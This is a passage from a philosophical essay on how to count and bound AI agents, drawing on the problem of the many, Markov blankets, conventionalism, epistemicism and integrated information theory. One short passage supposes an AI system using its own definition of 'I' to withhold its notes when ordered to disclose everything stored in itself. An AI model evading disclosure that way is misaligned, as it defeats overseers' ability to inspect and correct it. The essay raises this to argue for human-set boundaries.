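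The boundary examples do not by themselves show that agency is relative. A person with a stick and a person without one are different things, and both could be agents in every frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate this response and reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has, in a sense, the goal of setting it to 20°, so some further principle has to exclude such goals. The same system can also pass or fail the adaptation condition depending on how adaptation is defined. A fixed rule that gives each input its own output is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

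They call these choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the fact that someone has to make them. They don't settle how to choose a frame, but suggest developing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us explain or predict it.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose a necessary condition for agency based on how a system processes information. Class I systems react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but transform inputs by fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of the system's own activity, and only these systems can be agents.

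This condition is more objective than judging how useful it is to call something an agent, but it still requires a boundary. Suppose an AI model never changes, but the system keeps a file of working instructions and rewrites it after each task. If the boundary includes the file, the system changes its own rules and arguably belongs in Class III, but if it includes only the model, the rules are fixed and the file is just another input. Kagan and colleagues note that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another. In the 120-unit example, the rules never change, so every candidate fails the condition and it can't help us choose among them.

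The objection also confuses being relative with being subjective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but it is still a matter of fact, and physics has exact rules for converting one measurement into the other. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a formal study of agenthood, takes a similar position. Its measures depend on choices such as what counts as outside and how far ahead one looks, but it treats these choices as part of specifying the layer under study and compares results only when the choices match. The boundary in the 120-unit example is objective in the same way, since anyone who uses the same measure, time step and tolerance will find the same boundary. Abel and colleagues do not yet have rules for converting between frames, and acknowledge that they have not defined a reference frame rigorously.

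### Blankets as tools or borders

Researchers who use Markov blankets, the sets of variables that screen an inside from an outside, have had a similar dispute. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for analysing a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real borders between a thing and its surroundings. They object to arguments that move from one to the other, because a blanket in a scientist's model of an animal is not by itself evidence of a border in the animal.

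In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies that both kinds of blanket are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for systems that change over time. Similarly, 1 is the same number whether we treat it as a whole number or a real number, although only the real numbers include others between 1 and 2. Ramstead also denies that the free energy principle requires real borders. On this instrumentalist reading, scientific models are useful fictions, and a blanket is part of a model of a boundary. Researchers can still test such models against data and improve them.

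In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but argue that it marks the two ends of a scale. A researcher can start by using a blanket as a tool, then add the mechanisms that maintain the boundary, such as the processes that produce an organism's border from within. As the model becomes more specific about causes, it becomes more reasonable to think that it describes something real.

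The access rules that control which programs can write to an AI agent's memory would be a comparable mechanism. They would give a causal reason to put another customer's programs outside the agent's boundary, but would not determine whether a log that only receives data is inside it.

Ramstead's tests have a similar limit. Neighbouring blankets in the chain of 1,000 variables describe the chain equally well, so no data about it could favour one over the other. A modeller who wants a tool can use either, and only someone who believes that the chain contains one real border has to explain which blanket marks it.

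### Practices that create agents

According to the creation view, our practices help bring objects into existence, rather than only choosing among existing candidates. Einheuser discusses a version by the philosopher Alan Sidelle, on which the world without our concepts is "just so much stuff". On his version, an object must have definite conditions for remaining the same thing, and only our practices supply these. A hibiscus survives losing a leaf but not being dried and woven into a basket, because that is how we track plants. If we had tracked something that survives the weaving, that object would have existed instead. If agents are objects of this kind, the puzzle's third claim is also false on this view, because a candidate that nobody's practices pick out does not make up an object.

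The view seems to have an absurd consequence: if our conventions had been different, there would have been no mountains in Africa. Einheuser answers by representing a possible world as a pair (*s*, *c*). The substratum, *s*, is what the world supplies, including the shape of the land and the way people talk. The carving, *c*, is a way of dividing the substratum into objects. We can then imagine different conventions in two ways:

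- *Change s and keep c.* People talk differently, but we describe their world with our own concepts. Africa still has mountains.
- *Keep s and change c.* The land is exactly as it is, but we describe it with concepts that pick out no mountains. On this description, there are none.

Conventionalists claim that mountains would disappear if we divided the world into objects differently, but this does not imply that the land would change shape. The underlying reality also limits which objects we can get by dividing it, so no division would put mountains on a flat plain.

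The same distinction helps explain how an agent can exist before anyone has a convention for it. Suppose a system runs all day on Monday and its engineers first adopt a tolerance on Tuesday. On the selection view, the agent existed on Monday and only the label is new. In Einheuser's framework, the creation view also implies that the agent existed on Monday, because we apply Tuesday's carving to Monday's substratum.

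It also answers the worry that people could not have created themselves by convention, since somebody had to exist first to adopt the convention. Einheuser imagines extreme physicalists who describe everything as microscopic particles. Their carving of our world contains no people, although by our carving they are people. The worry is less pressing for AI agents, because human engineers and users usually exist first.

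Einheuser's defence relies on our habit of describing imaginary situations with our actual concepts. *Against Conventional Wisdom* (2020) argues that we don't always do this, for example when we negotiate what a word should mean. An auditor who says "If we counted logs, part of the agent would still be on that disk" is asking listeners to imagine drawing the agent's boundary differently while the disk's contents stay the same.

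But the more successful this defence is, the less the creation view adds. Einheuser concedes that, by our actual standards, objects don't depend on our practices, and finds no conclusive argument against the rival view that all the possible objects exist and convention selects among them. The creation view has the slight advantage of avoiding a vast population of strange objects, such as a substance just like water except that it could not exist at any other temperature. That advantage is small in the 120-unit example, where selection is enough because it isn't extravagant to believe in a collection of 100 bits.

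The status of a person is a better case for creation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve practical problems, rather than as a property to discover. A society could make an AI system a party to contracts, with penalties for breaking them, without first deciding whether it is conscious. Societies can also confer some parts of the bundle without the others. The paper likens an ownerless AI agent that causes harm to a ship, because its obligations to others are what matter. An AI that a community came to regard as an elder would be more like a river with legal personhood, where the important obligations are the ones people have to it.

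Societies can create this kind of status, but it isn't the same as agency, because a system that lost its legal personhood could still run code and pursue goals. Leibo and colleagues also want the bundle of obligations to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify its bearer and hold it to account, so somebody still has to specify which files and processes bear it. These obligations can be separated, so they don't all need the same boundary. For example, a duty to preserve records has to cover the logs, but an order to stop acting needs to cover only the core.

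### Two conventions for one system

Suppose an auditor applies a tolerance of 0 to the 120-unit example and counts 120 units in the agent, while an engineer applies a tolerance of 0.002 bits per unit and counts 100. If someone erases the 20 fringe units, the auditor will say the agent has lost a sixth of its parts, and the engineer will say it is intact. Neither is mistaken, because they agree about every bit in the system and differ only in the tolerance they apply. Under each convention, there is one agent.

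The difference can still cause trouble. If the auditor asks the engineer to delete the agent, the engineer may erase 100 units and leave the logs, which may contain a customer's data. They need to know whose convention applies to the request.

*Community-Made Selves* (Longenecker 2021) considers the same question for people. Private conventionalists, including Kovacs, think each person's own attitudes determine what "I" refers to. Longenecker thinks the community's attitudes matter too. In Longenecker's example, a man wakes after an emergency teletransportation. He comes from a community that believes teletransportation kills the traveller and produces a duplicate, so he takes a new name, Jurgen, and says he is less than a year old. Everyone around him, however, regards teletransportation as fast travel. His friend Seika tells him that by "you" she means someone who survives it, and that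 he did go to school.

Kovacs argues that the speaker's "I" has priority. If a person we had been addressing as "you" turned out to be an outer shell with a tiny alien controlling it from inside, we should start calling the alien "you", but the alien wouldn't have to start calling the shell "I". Longenecker replies that we would adjust because we had learned that the shell is only a vehicle, not because we were deferring to the alien's opinion. Jurgen and Seika have no such discovery to make. Each has some reason to adopt the other's usage, and what "I" and "you" refer to in their later conversations depends on what they agree.

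Longenecker calls this semantic negotiation. The speakers may settle on a single usage, or they may agree to interpret each question by the asker's usage, as a British and an American speaker might do with "tea", which in Britain can mean a meal. The auditor and the engineer could do either, but a single usage is safer when a request passes through several people, because the last of them may not know who made the request.

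The people who supervise an AI system have good reason to fix its boundary themselves rather than let the system do it. If an AI system's own informed use of "I" determined its boundary, a system ordered to disclose everything stored in itself could comply while withholding its notes, as long as it consistently treated them as separate from itself.

Disagreement is harder for the creation view. If the engineer's practice creates a 100-unit agent and the auditor's creates a 120-unit agent, the system may contain two agents. Einheuser calls two carvings compatible when some third carving includes all the objects of both. If these two carvings are compatible, anyone who drew a line around a different selection of log bits could add another agent, up to a total of 1,048,576. To prevent this, defenders of the view have to say that no acceptable carving contains two massively overlapping agents,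 which is the same overlap rule that supervaluationists use.

On the selection view, disagreement doesn't create any agents. The engineer uses "agent" for one set of units and the auditor uses it for another, and neither uses it for both. But the count also depends on convention. Someone could decide to call every candidate in the near-optimal set an agent and truthfully report more than a million agents. Conventionalists can call this usage inconvenient, but they can't say that the count is wrong.

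### Better and worse conventions

Some conventions are arbitrary, such as driving on the left, where any choice would do as long as everyone makes the same one. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* points out that many social practices are not like this. For example, how we punish wrongdoers is in some sense a convention, but it matters which form of punishment we choose. The choice of an agent's boundary also matters when people use it to predict what a system will do.

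Suppose we replace core unit 7 with fringe unit 7, its noisy copy. The new candidate still has 100 units, 99 of them shared with the core. But if we observe only the units inside the boundary, we can no longer predict core unit 7 well. Its own present value carries 0.919 bits about its next value. The copy carries only about 0.027 bits because it is wrong 40% of the time and one step out of date. Agreeing to call this candidate the agent would not make core unit 7 easier to predict from the units inside the boundary.

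The engineer's boundary is also better than the auditor's for prediction, though for a different reason. Both give equally good predictions of the core, but the engineer has 20 fewer units to measure. For anyone who wants to predict the core without taking useless measurements, 100 units is in fact the better choice. The auditor wants to know where copies of the data are, and so has good reason to use a different boundary.

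Once someone has specified a purpose, which boundary serves it best is a matter of fact. Whether a boundary is the best one for predicting the core, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone has agreed. A conventionalist who thought prediction was the only purpose that mattered would be close to believing in a real boundary, discovered by finding the candidate that gives the best predictions for the least effort.

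People with the same purpose may still draw a system's boundary differently if some can measure the system more easily than others. If some of its memory is short-lived, a user who can measure that memory easily may find it worth tracking, while a user who can't leaves it out. Both have chosen correctly for their own circumstances. The difficulty of measuring depends on the user, not the system, so it can't show which boundary is the system's real one.

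## One exact boundary, known or not

Epistemicists believe that a system has one real boundary and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On their view, the word "agent" has an exact meaning, so each candidate either is an agent or isn't, but people can't find out which. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of this view. If epistemicists are right, one of the 1,048,576 candidates in the 120-unit example is the agent. If that candidate has 112 units, then "The agent has exactly 112 units" is true, although nobody will ever know it.

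Epistemicism keeps the logic simple. One particular candidate makes "There is exactly one agent" true. "Fringe unit 7 belongs to the agent" is true if and only if fringe unit 7 belongs to the agent, a principle that supervaluationists struggle to keep. But "agent" could have an exact meaning and still apply to 300 of the candidates, or to all of them, so epistemicists need the same overlap rule as supervaluationists to guarantee a count of one.

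The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that epistemicists can address Unger's missing selection principle by pointing to how people use the word, even if nobody can state how usage selects one candidate.

Williamson argues that we can't know the exact boundary because the meaning of "agent" is unstable. It depends on countless details of how people use the word. If a few people had used it slightly differently, it would have referred to a slightly different candidate, and nobody would have noticed. If someone guesses correctly that the agent has 112 units, their guess isn't knowledge because it is right only by luck. They would have made the same guess if the meaning had been slightly different, and been wrong. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of the paper that vague words have exact limits, but argue that this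 explanation of why we can't know them is unsatisfactory.

Exact limits are also hard to believe in. Merlo points out that people think of Kilimanjaro as having no precise edge, but epistemicists have to say it has one. Williamson concedes that such limits are "in a sense unimaginable" but doesn't count this as an argument against them. Watson, in *Vagueness*, argues that epistemicists aren't committed to sharp borderlines at all. Even if that is right, the agent still has an exact list of parts if each of the 20 sentences that place a fringe unit in it is either true or false.

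### Why the many are harder than the heap

A word has its meaning because of more basic facts, mostly about how people use it. The philosopher John Burgess objected that there are too few such facts to give a vague word an exact meaning. Williamson replied that people who believe in indeterminacy already need a theory of which sentences are true. He adopts that theory and adds the rule that a simple sentence is false if nothing makes it true.

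The rule works fairly well for heaps. Suppose we line up piles of sand from largest to smallest. Usage makes "This is a heap" true of the large piles, but nothing makes it true of the first doubtful pile, so the sentence is false there and that pile is not a heap. The boundary falls where the clear cases end, assuming they end at an exact point, which they may not.

Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, shows that Williamson's rule breaks down for the problem of the many. Nothing makes it true of any particular collection of atoms that it is a mountain, because other collections are equally good candidates. By the rule, then, none of the collections is a mountain, yet epistemicists believe that one of them is. Likewise, nothing makes any candidate's exact mass the mass of Kilimanjaro, so by the rule Kilimanjaro has none of those masses.

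Burgess tried to make the point with a patch of colour on the border between red and orange, which would be neither under Williamson's rule. Weatherson thinks this example is harmless to epistemicists, since they can accept that some colours lie strictly between red and orange. Kilimanjaro can't lie between the candidates in this way, because it has to coincide with one of them.

In the 120-unit example, the rule leads to a contradiction. With a tolerance of 0.024 bits, for each fringe unit, nothing makes it true that the unit belongs to the agent. The rule therefore excludes all the fringe units, and the agent is the core of 100 units. But nothing makes "The agent has exactly 100 units" true either, so by the same rule that sentence is false. An epistemicist could apply the rule only to sentences about single parts and work out the total from them, which would make the agent the core. With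 Unger's two clouds, however, this would exclude both the left-hand and the right-hand droplet, leaving a collection that is neither of the two candidates.

*Vague Objects*, a thesis that compares three views of vagueness, similarly concludes that epistemicists have the simplest solution to the problem of the many, but that a name like "Kilimanjaro" is unlikely to refer to exactly one object because so many objects are so similar.

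Epistemicists could appeal to naturalness as well as usage. Weatherson thinks a little vagueness may disappear because some meanings are more natural than others. "Tall woman", for example, might mean a woman in the top quarter by height, which is a more natural property than being over 1,681 millimetres tall. Similarly, the bare core and the full set of 120 units are more natural candidates than the core plus fringe units 2, 7 and 13, but that still leaves two candidates.

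An exact meaning for "agent" is hardest to explain when parts are interchangeable. The philosopher Robert Brandom raised this kind of problem for the two square roots of −1, *i* and −*i*. If we swapped them throughout mathematics, every theorem would remain true, so it is hard to see how usage could make "*i*" refer to one rather than the other. It would be just as hard to explain how "agent" came to include fringe unit 7 but not fringe unit 8.

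### Brute facts about what makes up an object

The philosopher Ned Markosian puts the exact boundary in the world instead of in the meaning of a word. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, some collections of things make up an object and others don't, and nothing explains which do. If only one collection of droplets makes up an object, there is only one cloud. This solution rejects the puzzle's third claim, that each candidate makes up an object. Markosian also argues that the view fits our intuitions about when things make up something. Nobody has to explain how a word refers to one object out of a million, because the other objects don't exist.

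The philosopher Terence Horgan accepts that explanations have to stop somewhere, but finds it incredible that they should stop at a multitude of unconnected facts about particular collections. The fringe units strengthen this objection. Suppose the core made up an object together with fringe units 3 and 11, but not with 3 and 12. Since units 11 and 12 are interchangeable, nothing about them could explain the difference.

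The philosopher Peter van Inwagen allows parthood to be a matter of degree, so that a loose hair might be part of a cat to degree 0.7. Hudson objects that this only adds candidates, since another cat could have the same hair as a part to degree 0.6. Van Inwagen replies that there is no such other cat, which is much like Markosian's answer.

### What more data would settle

The ignorance epistemicists have in mind differs from the ordinary ignorance that an engineer can reduce by collecting data. In the 120-unit example, one fringe unit raises A* by 0.00116 bits, and we can calculate how long it takes to detect that increase.

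A fringe bit copies the previous value of its core bit. While the core bit stays the same, its old and new values are equal, so a copy of one looks like a copy of the other. They differ only when the core bit flips, which happens once in 100 steps on average. At a flip, the fringe bit matches the old value with probability 0.6. If it depended only on the new value, it would match the old one with probability 0.402. The average evidence from one flip, in bits, is therefore

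0.6 log₂ (0.6 / 0.402) + 0.4 log₂ (0.4 / 0.598) = 0.115.

With one flip per 100 steps, that is 0.00115 bits per step. Steps without a flip contribute another 0.00001, which brings the total to 0.00116, exactly the gain in A*. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the engineer needs log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of evidence:

6.64 / 0.00116 ≈ 5,700 steps.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3,700 steps, and measuring the size of the gain to within about 10% takes roughly 20,000. These are best-case figures for an engineer who already knows which core bit each fringe bit copies. Still, a machine that runs 1,000 steps per second would produce the longest of these records in about 20 seconds, and one record would cover all 20 fringe units.

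Suppose the engineer knows every probability in the system exactly, and therefore every candidate's score. The scores still don't show whether "agent" applies to the candidate with 100 units, the one with 120 or one in between. A longer record would only confirm them. On Williamson's view, a survey of how people use the word wouldn't settle the question either, because nobody can trace how small differences in usage affect the word's exact meaning.

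The hidden boundary therefore has no practical use. Two engineers who disagree about whether the agent includes fringe unit 7 may be disagreeing about a fact, but to do their work they have to choose a boundary that suits their purpose, as conventionalists recommend.

### A theory with a single winner

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers an exact boundary that can in principle be calculated. It includes a rule for choosing one system from any set of overlapping candidates. Its proponents adopt the rule because they think every experience is definite, but anyone can apply the mathematics to a system of interacting parts.

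Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, define a score, φₛ, that measures how far a set of units works as a whole:

1. Take a candidate in its present state, and treat everything outside it as fixed.
2. Find the next state and the previous state about which the present state is most informative.
3. Cut the candidate into parts by replacing some of the connections between them with random noise, and calculate how much of this information is lost.
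4. Find the weakest point, which is the cut that does the least damage relative to the most that such a cut could do. The smaller of the two losses at this cut, past or future, is φₛ.

If the chosen next state has probability *p* when the candidate is intact and *q* after the cut, the loss for the future is *p* log₂ (*p*/*q*).

Unlike A*, this score can fall when a candidate grows, because it depends on the probability of a single chosen state, and noisy units make any single state less probable. Marshall and colleagues describe four units whose present state fixes their next state exactly, which gives 4 bits of information about the future before any cuts. If one unit has a 0.6 probability of taking its expected value, like a fringe bit copying its core bit, the information drops to 1.95 bits.

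The winner, called a complex, is the candidate with the highest score:

S* = argmax φₛ.

The rule excludes any candidate that shares even one unit with the winner. The search then continues among the remaining units, so complexes never overlap. The justification is a principle that "what exists is what exists the most". *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three units. Two of them score 0.17 together, all three score 0.13, and one of the pair scores 0.06 alone. The pair is a complex and the trio is not, although the trio's score is about three quarters of the pair's. A trio that scored 0.1699 would also be excluded, because the rule makes no allowance for near-ties.

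If the best candidates overlap and tie exactly, Albantakis and colleagues reject them all and choose the next best candidate that isn't tied with another.

### One hundred complexes, none or one

In the 120-unit example, this rule eliminates all million candidates. φₛ is zero unless each unit in a candidate can affect every other, directly or through intermediate units. Fringe units affect nothing, and core units don't affect one another, so any candidate with two or more units scores zero, including the core alone.

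That leaves single units. A fringe bit scores zero because it has no influence even on itself, but a core bit influences its own next value. The definition of a cut requires at least two parts, which a single unit doesn't have, yet Albantakis and colleagues give a single unit a positive score in their example. If replacing a core bit's influence on itself with noise counts as a cut, each core bit scores 0.99 log₂ (0.99 / 0.5) = 0.976. The core bits tie, but they don't overlap, so all 100 are complexes. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) uses a formal version of the theory in which single units score zero. In that version the core and fringe bits contain no complexes, so neither way of scoring single units gives exactly one complex.

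The result is quite different if the core units interact. Mayeux studies a ring of *N* units in which each unit reads itself and its next two neighbours, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. Mayeux shows that if *N* is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring is a complex in every state. It scores at least 4, and every smaller set of its units scores less than 4.

The proof counts the units that a cut damages by removing one of their inputs. Any smaller set has a gap in the ring, and a cut that starts next to the gap can split the set roughly in half while damaging only one unit. The full ring has no gap, so it has no comparable weak point. When every unit is on, a smaller set's score can't exceed the number of units damaged at its weakest point. That number is a whole number below 4, so no smaller set scores more than 3.

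Before this proof, researchers had calculated φₛ only for particular small systems, usually with about a dozen units or fewer. AI assistants wrote the formal proofs under Mayeux's direction, and the proof checker Lean verified every step. The proof shows that the theory's conditions, including the rule of a single winner, can all hold at once in systems of unlimited size.

A ring of 100 units meets Mayeux's conditions, so it can replace the core in our example. Suppose 20 fringe bits copy units of this ring with the usual error rate and affect nothing. Every candidate that includes a fringe bit scores zero, and every smaller part of the ring loses to the whole, so the only complex is the ring, with exactly 100 units. When all the ring's units are on, its lead over every other candidate is at least 1, so any tolerance below 1 would also leave only the ring.

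A* could not single out one of the 1,048,576 candidates. The ring's present state can be worked out completely from its next state, so a copy of an old value adds no information. If all the ring's states are equally likely, every candidate scores exactly 100 bits.

For this system, φₛ is the kind of principle Unger thought was missing, because it selects one candidate by a wide margin and gives a reason for selecting it. But it selects a complex, so someone who wants to count agents still has to argue that "agent" refers to complexes.

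### Weak links and exact ties

Even if one system has a clear winner, others may not. Mayeux notes that integrated information can jump when the wiring changes slightly, and a simpler ring shows how this can change the number of complexes. Suppose each of 100 units copies the one before it. Any smaller set of units has a break in the loop and scores zero, so the ring is the only complex. Now suppose one of the 100 links becomes noisy. At an error rate of 49.9%, the ring scores only about 0.0014, but it is still the only complex because every smaller set scores zero. At 50%, the link carries no information, which breaks the loop, and the number of complexes falls from one to zero. Between those two error rates, A* changes by about three millionths of a bit.

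Ties cause a different problem. Suppose 20 fringe units read from and write to the same core units in the same way, and currently hold the same value. Candidates that combine the whole core with the same number of fringe units have equal scores. If the core plus ten fringe units scored highest, 184,756 candidates would tie and all of them would lose. Among the candidates that contain the whole core, only the bare core and the core plus all 20 fringe units have no such ties, so only those two could win. Tiny differences between the fringe units would break the tie and could make the core plus one particular set of ten the winner.

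The tie rule is also hard to reconcile with the principle behind it. If what exists is what exists the most, a candidate shouldn't come to exist because two better ones tied. In Mayeux's definition, a complex must outscore every candidate that overlaps it. When two overlapping candidates tie for first place, no candidate that overlaps them can meet this condition, but the search described by Albantakis and colleagues may choose such a candidate. The two definitions can give different counts as a result.

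Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, raise a similar problem about the size of the units. In the theory, the highest score also determines whether the units are single neurons, groups of neurons or something else. Moon and Pae ask what would happen if a large brain region and a few neurons in the visual cortex shared the highest score. They were writing about an earlier version of the theory, and the current tie rule would exclude both if they overlapped.

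### Whether the score is well defined

An exact boundary also requires an exact score for every candidate. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, identify three obstacles in the theory's previous version:

- *Distance.* The calculation compares probability distributions, and there are several ways to measure the distance between them, with no natural choice.
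- *Finite states.* The calculation treats all past states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity with no upper or lower limit.
- *Memory.* The next state must depend only on the present one, and not on earlier history.

Albantakis and colleagues respond to the problem of distance with a new measure, which they say is the only one that meets three requirements drawn from the theory. They still assume that a system has finitely many states and that its next state doesn't depend on its earlier history. Digital hardware has finitely many states, so for AI systems the assumption about history is the bigger problem.

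Barrett and Mediano illustrate the problem with a number that goes up or down by 1 at random, while an observer records only whether it is above some threshold. The chance that it stays above the threshold depends on how far above it already is, which the observer doesn't record. An engineer who recorded only whether each instance was busy or idle would have a similar problem, because what an instance does next also depends on its context. A more detailed description would avoid the problem, but the theory requires the highest score across all levels of description, so a single level with no defined score can leave the maximum undefined.

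Even a well-defined system can have more than one value of Φ, a related quantity that sums the causal structure inside a complex. Mayeux points out that several possible causes or effects can tie for best, and that Φ can depend on which one we choose. This can make it unclear how much structure a complex has, but it doesn't affect the number of complexes, which depends only on φₛ.

The boundary is also hard to calculate. A system of 120 units has about 1.3 × 10³⁶ candidates, most of which can be cut in enormously many ways, and the standard software can handle only about a dozen units. A large AI system could therefore have an exact boundary under this theory that no computer could find by checking every candidate. Unlike the boundary Williamson believes in, however, this one can sometimes be established by proof, as it was for Mayeux's rings.

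## When the candidates differ by more than a few parts

If the candidates share almost all their parts, it rarely matters which of them is the agent, because anyone who stops the core they share stops them all. It matters more when candidates differ by a whole program. For example, a team of AI instances may keep running after one member stops, so someone who orders "Stop the agent" has to know whether "the agent" means the member or the team.

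### A garage and a second peak

Lewis knew that almost-identity did not cover every case. One exception is Fred's house, which might or might not include the attached garage. The house with the garage and the house without it share most of their parts, but Lewis did not think they were almost identical. If both are houses and we count by almost-identity, we wrongly conclude that Fred owns two houses.

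The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example from W. V. O. Quine. Something looks at first like one mountain with two peaks, but from closer up the peaks are only weakly connected, so one could also call them two mountains. Counting by almost-identity gives three mountains, the two peaks and the whole, because no two of these candidates are almost identical, yet nobody would say that there are three.

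These cases also weaken the claim that if one candidate qualifies, they all do. Unger's argument for that claim covers only minute differences, and a single peak differs from a whole mountain by much more than that. There could be a good reason why the whole is a mountain and its peaks are not, or the other way round, but both descriptions seem acceptable.

### An orchestrator and three sub-agents

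Suppose an orchestrator directs three sub-agents that compare suppliers for a customer, and all four instances write to a shared memory file. There are at least six candidates for being an agent: each of the four instances, the team without the file, and the team with it. If each instance's context contains 100,000 words and the file contains 2,000, the candidates overlap as follows, measured in words:

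| Pair of candidates | Number of pairs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The team with the file and the team without it | 1 | 99.5% |
| One instance and either version of the team | 8 | about 25% |
| Two different instances | 6 | 0% |

Only the two versions of the team share almost all their parts, so the classic puzzle applies to them. For the other 14 pairs, the question is instead whether the team is an agent, each member is, or both.

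Counting by almost-identity merges only the two versions of the team. At any threshold between 26% and 99%, it gives five agents: the team and its four members. At a threshold of 20%, each instance would match the team, so the chain rule would give one agent, while the separation rule would give four.

Five agents is a less absurd answer than three mountains. A company with four employees can owe money that none of them owes, and many people would accept the company as a fifth agent. The count therefore depends on whether one agent can contain others.

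### Counting by non-overlap

*Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (López de Sa 2013) proposes a rule that covers both the cat and the house. López de Sa rejects the supervaluationist answer because sharpenings are supposed to preserve clear cases, and that answer leaves no candidate that is definitely a cat. López de Sa argues that it is better to accept that all the candidates are cats and to explain why people count them as one.

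The explanation is that people often count things as separate only if they have no parts in common. On this rule, there are exactly *n* agents when two conditions hold:

- *n* agents share no parts with one another.
- Every agent shares some part with at least one of those *n*.

The two versions of Fred's house overlap, so he owns one house, and nobody has to decide how much overlap is enough. But the rule assumes that the house without its garage is also a house. Sider's intuition is that a large part of a house is not a house, and López de Sa has the opposite intuition.

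The rule comes from a footnote in which Lewis considers a square with both diagonals drawn. Someone may reasonably say that it contains four triangles, ignoring the four larger ones that each consist of two small ones. The rule makes this statement true, because the small triangles don't overlap and every large one overlaps some of them.

But the rule also makes other answers true. Two large triangles on opposite sides of a diagonal fill the square without overlapping, so every other triangle overlaps at least one of them, and "exactly two" is true. "Exactly three" is also true, because we can instead take one large triangle and the two small ones in the other half.

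The same thing happens with the orchestrator and its sub-agents if the team and its members are all agents. "There is exactly one agent" is true because the team is an agent and every other agent overlaps it. "There are exactly four agents" is true because the four instances share no parts and the team overlaps them all. "Exactly two" and "exactly three" are false because any two or three members leave out at least one other member, which overlaps none of them. If every group of cooperating instances also counted as an agent, every number from one to four would be correct.

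Defenders of the rule can reply that context determines which things a speaker is counting. Someone who says "four triangles" means the small ones, and someone who says "four agents" means the instances. This reply removes the contradiction, but the rule then only excludes a count of five agents, and context has to determine whether the count is one or four.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem, which is that someone may have three routes to the office that all start on the same driveway and end on the same stairs. Because the routes overlap, they count as one under the rule. A similar problem arises when a thousand instances work for unrelated customers but use one stored copy of a model's weights. If the weights are part of each instance, the instances overlap and count as one agent, but if the instances only use the weights, there are a thousand agents. We have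 to decide what belongs to an instance before we can apply the rule.

The rule also doesn't determine what a name refers to. López de Sa thinks that every candidate on the mat is a cat but that nothing settles which of them is Tibbles. This is harmless for cats because the candidates do almost everything together. But suppose a customer calls the AI system "Scout", and nothing settles whether that means the orchestrator or the team. If the orchestrator crashes while the sub-agents finish their work, "Scout has stopped" is true if the name refers to the orchestrator but false if it refers to the team.

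### One, four or five

The supervaluationist procedure described earlier puts the two versions of the team in one group and each of the four instances in a group of its own. If all five groups clearly contain agents, it gives a count of five. To avoid the similar result of three mountains, supervaluationists need a stronger overlap rule, under which no mountain can share any parts with another. If the same rule holds for agents, some sharpenings count the team and others count its members, so the procedure gives a range from one to four instead of a single definite count.

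That range is misleading, because if all three sub-agents are alike, no sharpening gives two or three. It would be better to say "There are one or four agents." If one sub-agent only reformatted text and was a borderline agent, some sharpenings would leave it out and give three. In both cases, "There is exactly one agent" is neither true nor false, whereas in the 120-unit example it was true on every sharpening.

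Conventionalists have to choose a level at which to count agents. A company that charges for each running instance has reason to count four, while a customer who wants a single supplier report may prefer to count one. The auditor and the engineer drew different boundaries around the 120-unit system, but both counted one agent. The company and the customer have purposes that lead to different counts, so a contract priced per agent has to specify the level.

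Epistemicists are in a somewhat better position here. It was hard to see how usage could select one of a million near-equal candidates, but a team and a sub-agent differ in many ways that affect how people talk about them. Usage might therefore favour one level, even if it left the exact boundary obscure. Integrated information theory never counts both levels, because its complexes can't overlap. Depending on the scores, it would count the team, some smaller candidates within it, or nothing.

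### Trunks, roots and personas

There are other possibilities besides the team and its members. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, shows why counting the parts of an AI system is harder than counting cats. It consists of around 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grow from one root system. We could count 47,000 trees, since felling one leaves the others standing, or a single organism weighing several thousand tons. A cutting planted elsewhere would have the same genes but separate roots, much like a copy of a model on another machine. A branch from a different aspen grafted onto one of the trunks would have different genes but share the same roots, much as instances of different models in an AI team can rely on one memory file.

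Researchers have proposed several ways of identifying the individual in a language model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, describes three that Beckmann and Butlin compare:

- A *virtual instance* is a stretch of processing in which one model carries information forward from earlier text. If another model takes over halfway through a conversation, a new virtual instance begins, even if the user notices nothing.
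- An *instance-persona* is the part of a virtual instance in which the model keeps to one persona, identified by a region of its internal activity.
- A *model-persona* groups all the stretches in which the same model has the same persona, across different virtual instances.

Suppose one model handles three conversations. It starts as a tutor in all three and later becomes an examiner in two of them. The case involves one set of weights, two model-personas, three virtual instances and five instance-personas. A model-persona and a virtual instance can overlap without either containing the other, so these candidates don't form a simple series from small to large.

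Some of these views also count kinds rather than individual running systems. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that two systems can realise the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. There can therefore be fewer selves than systems that realise them.

### Which boundary models prefer

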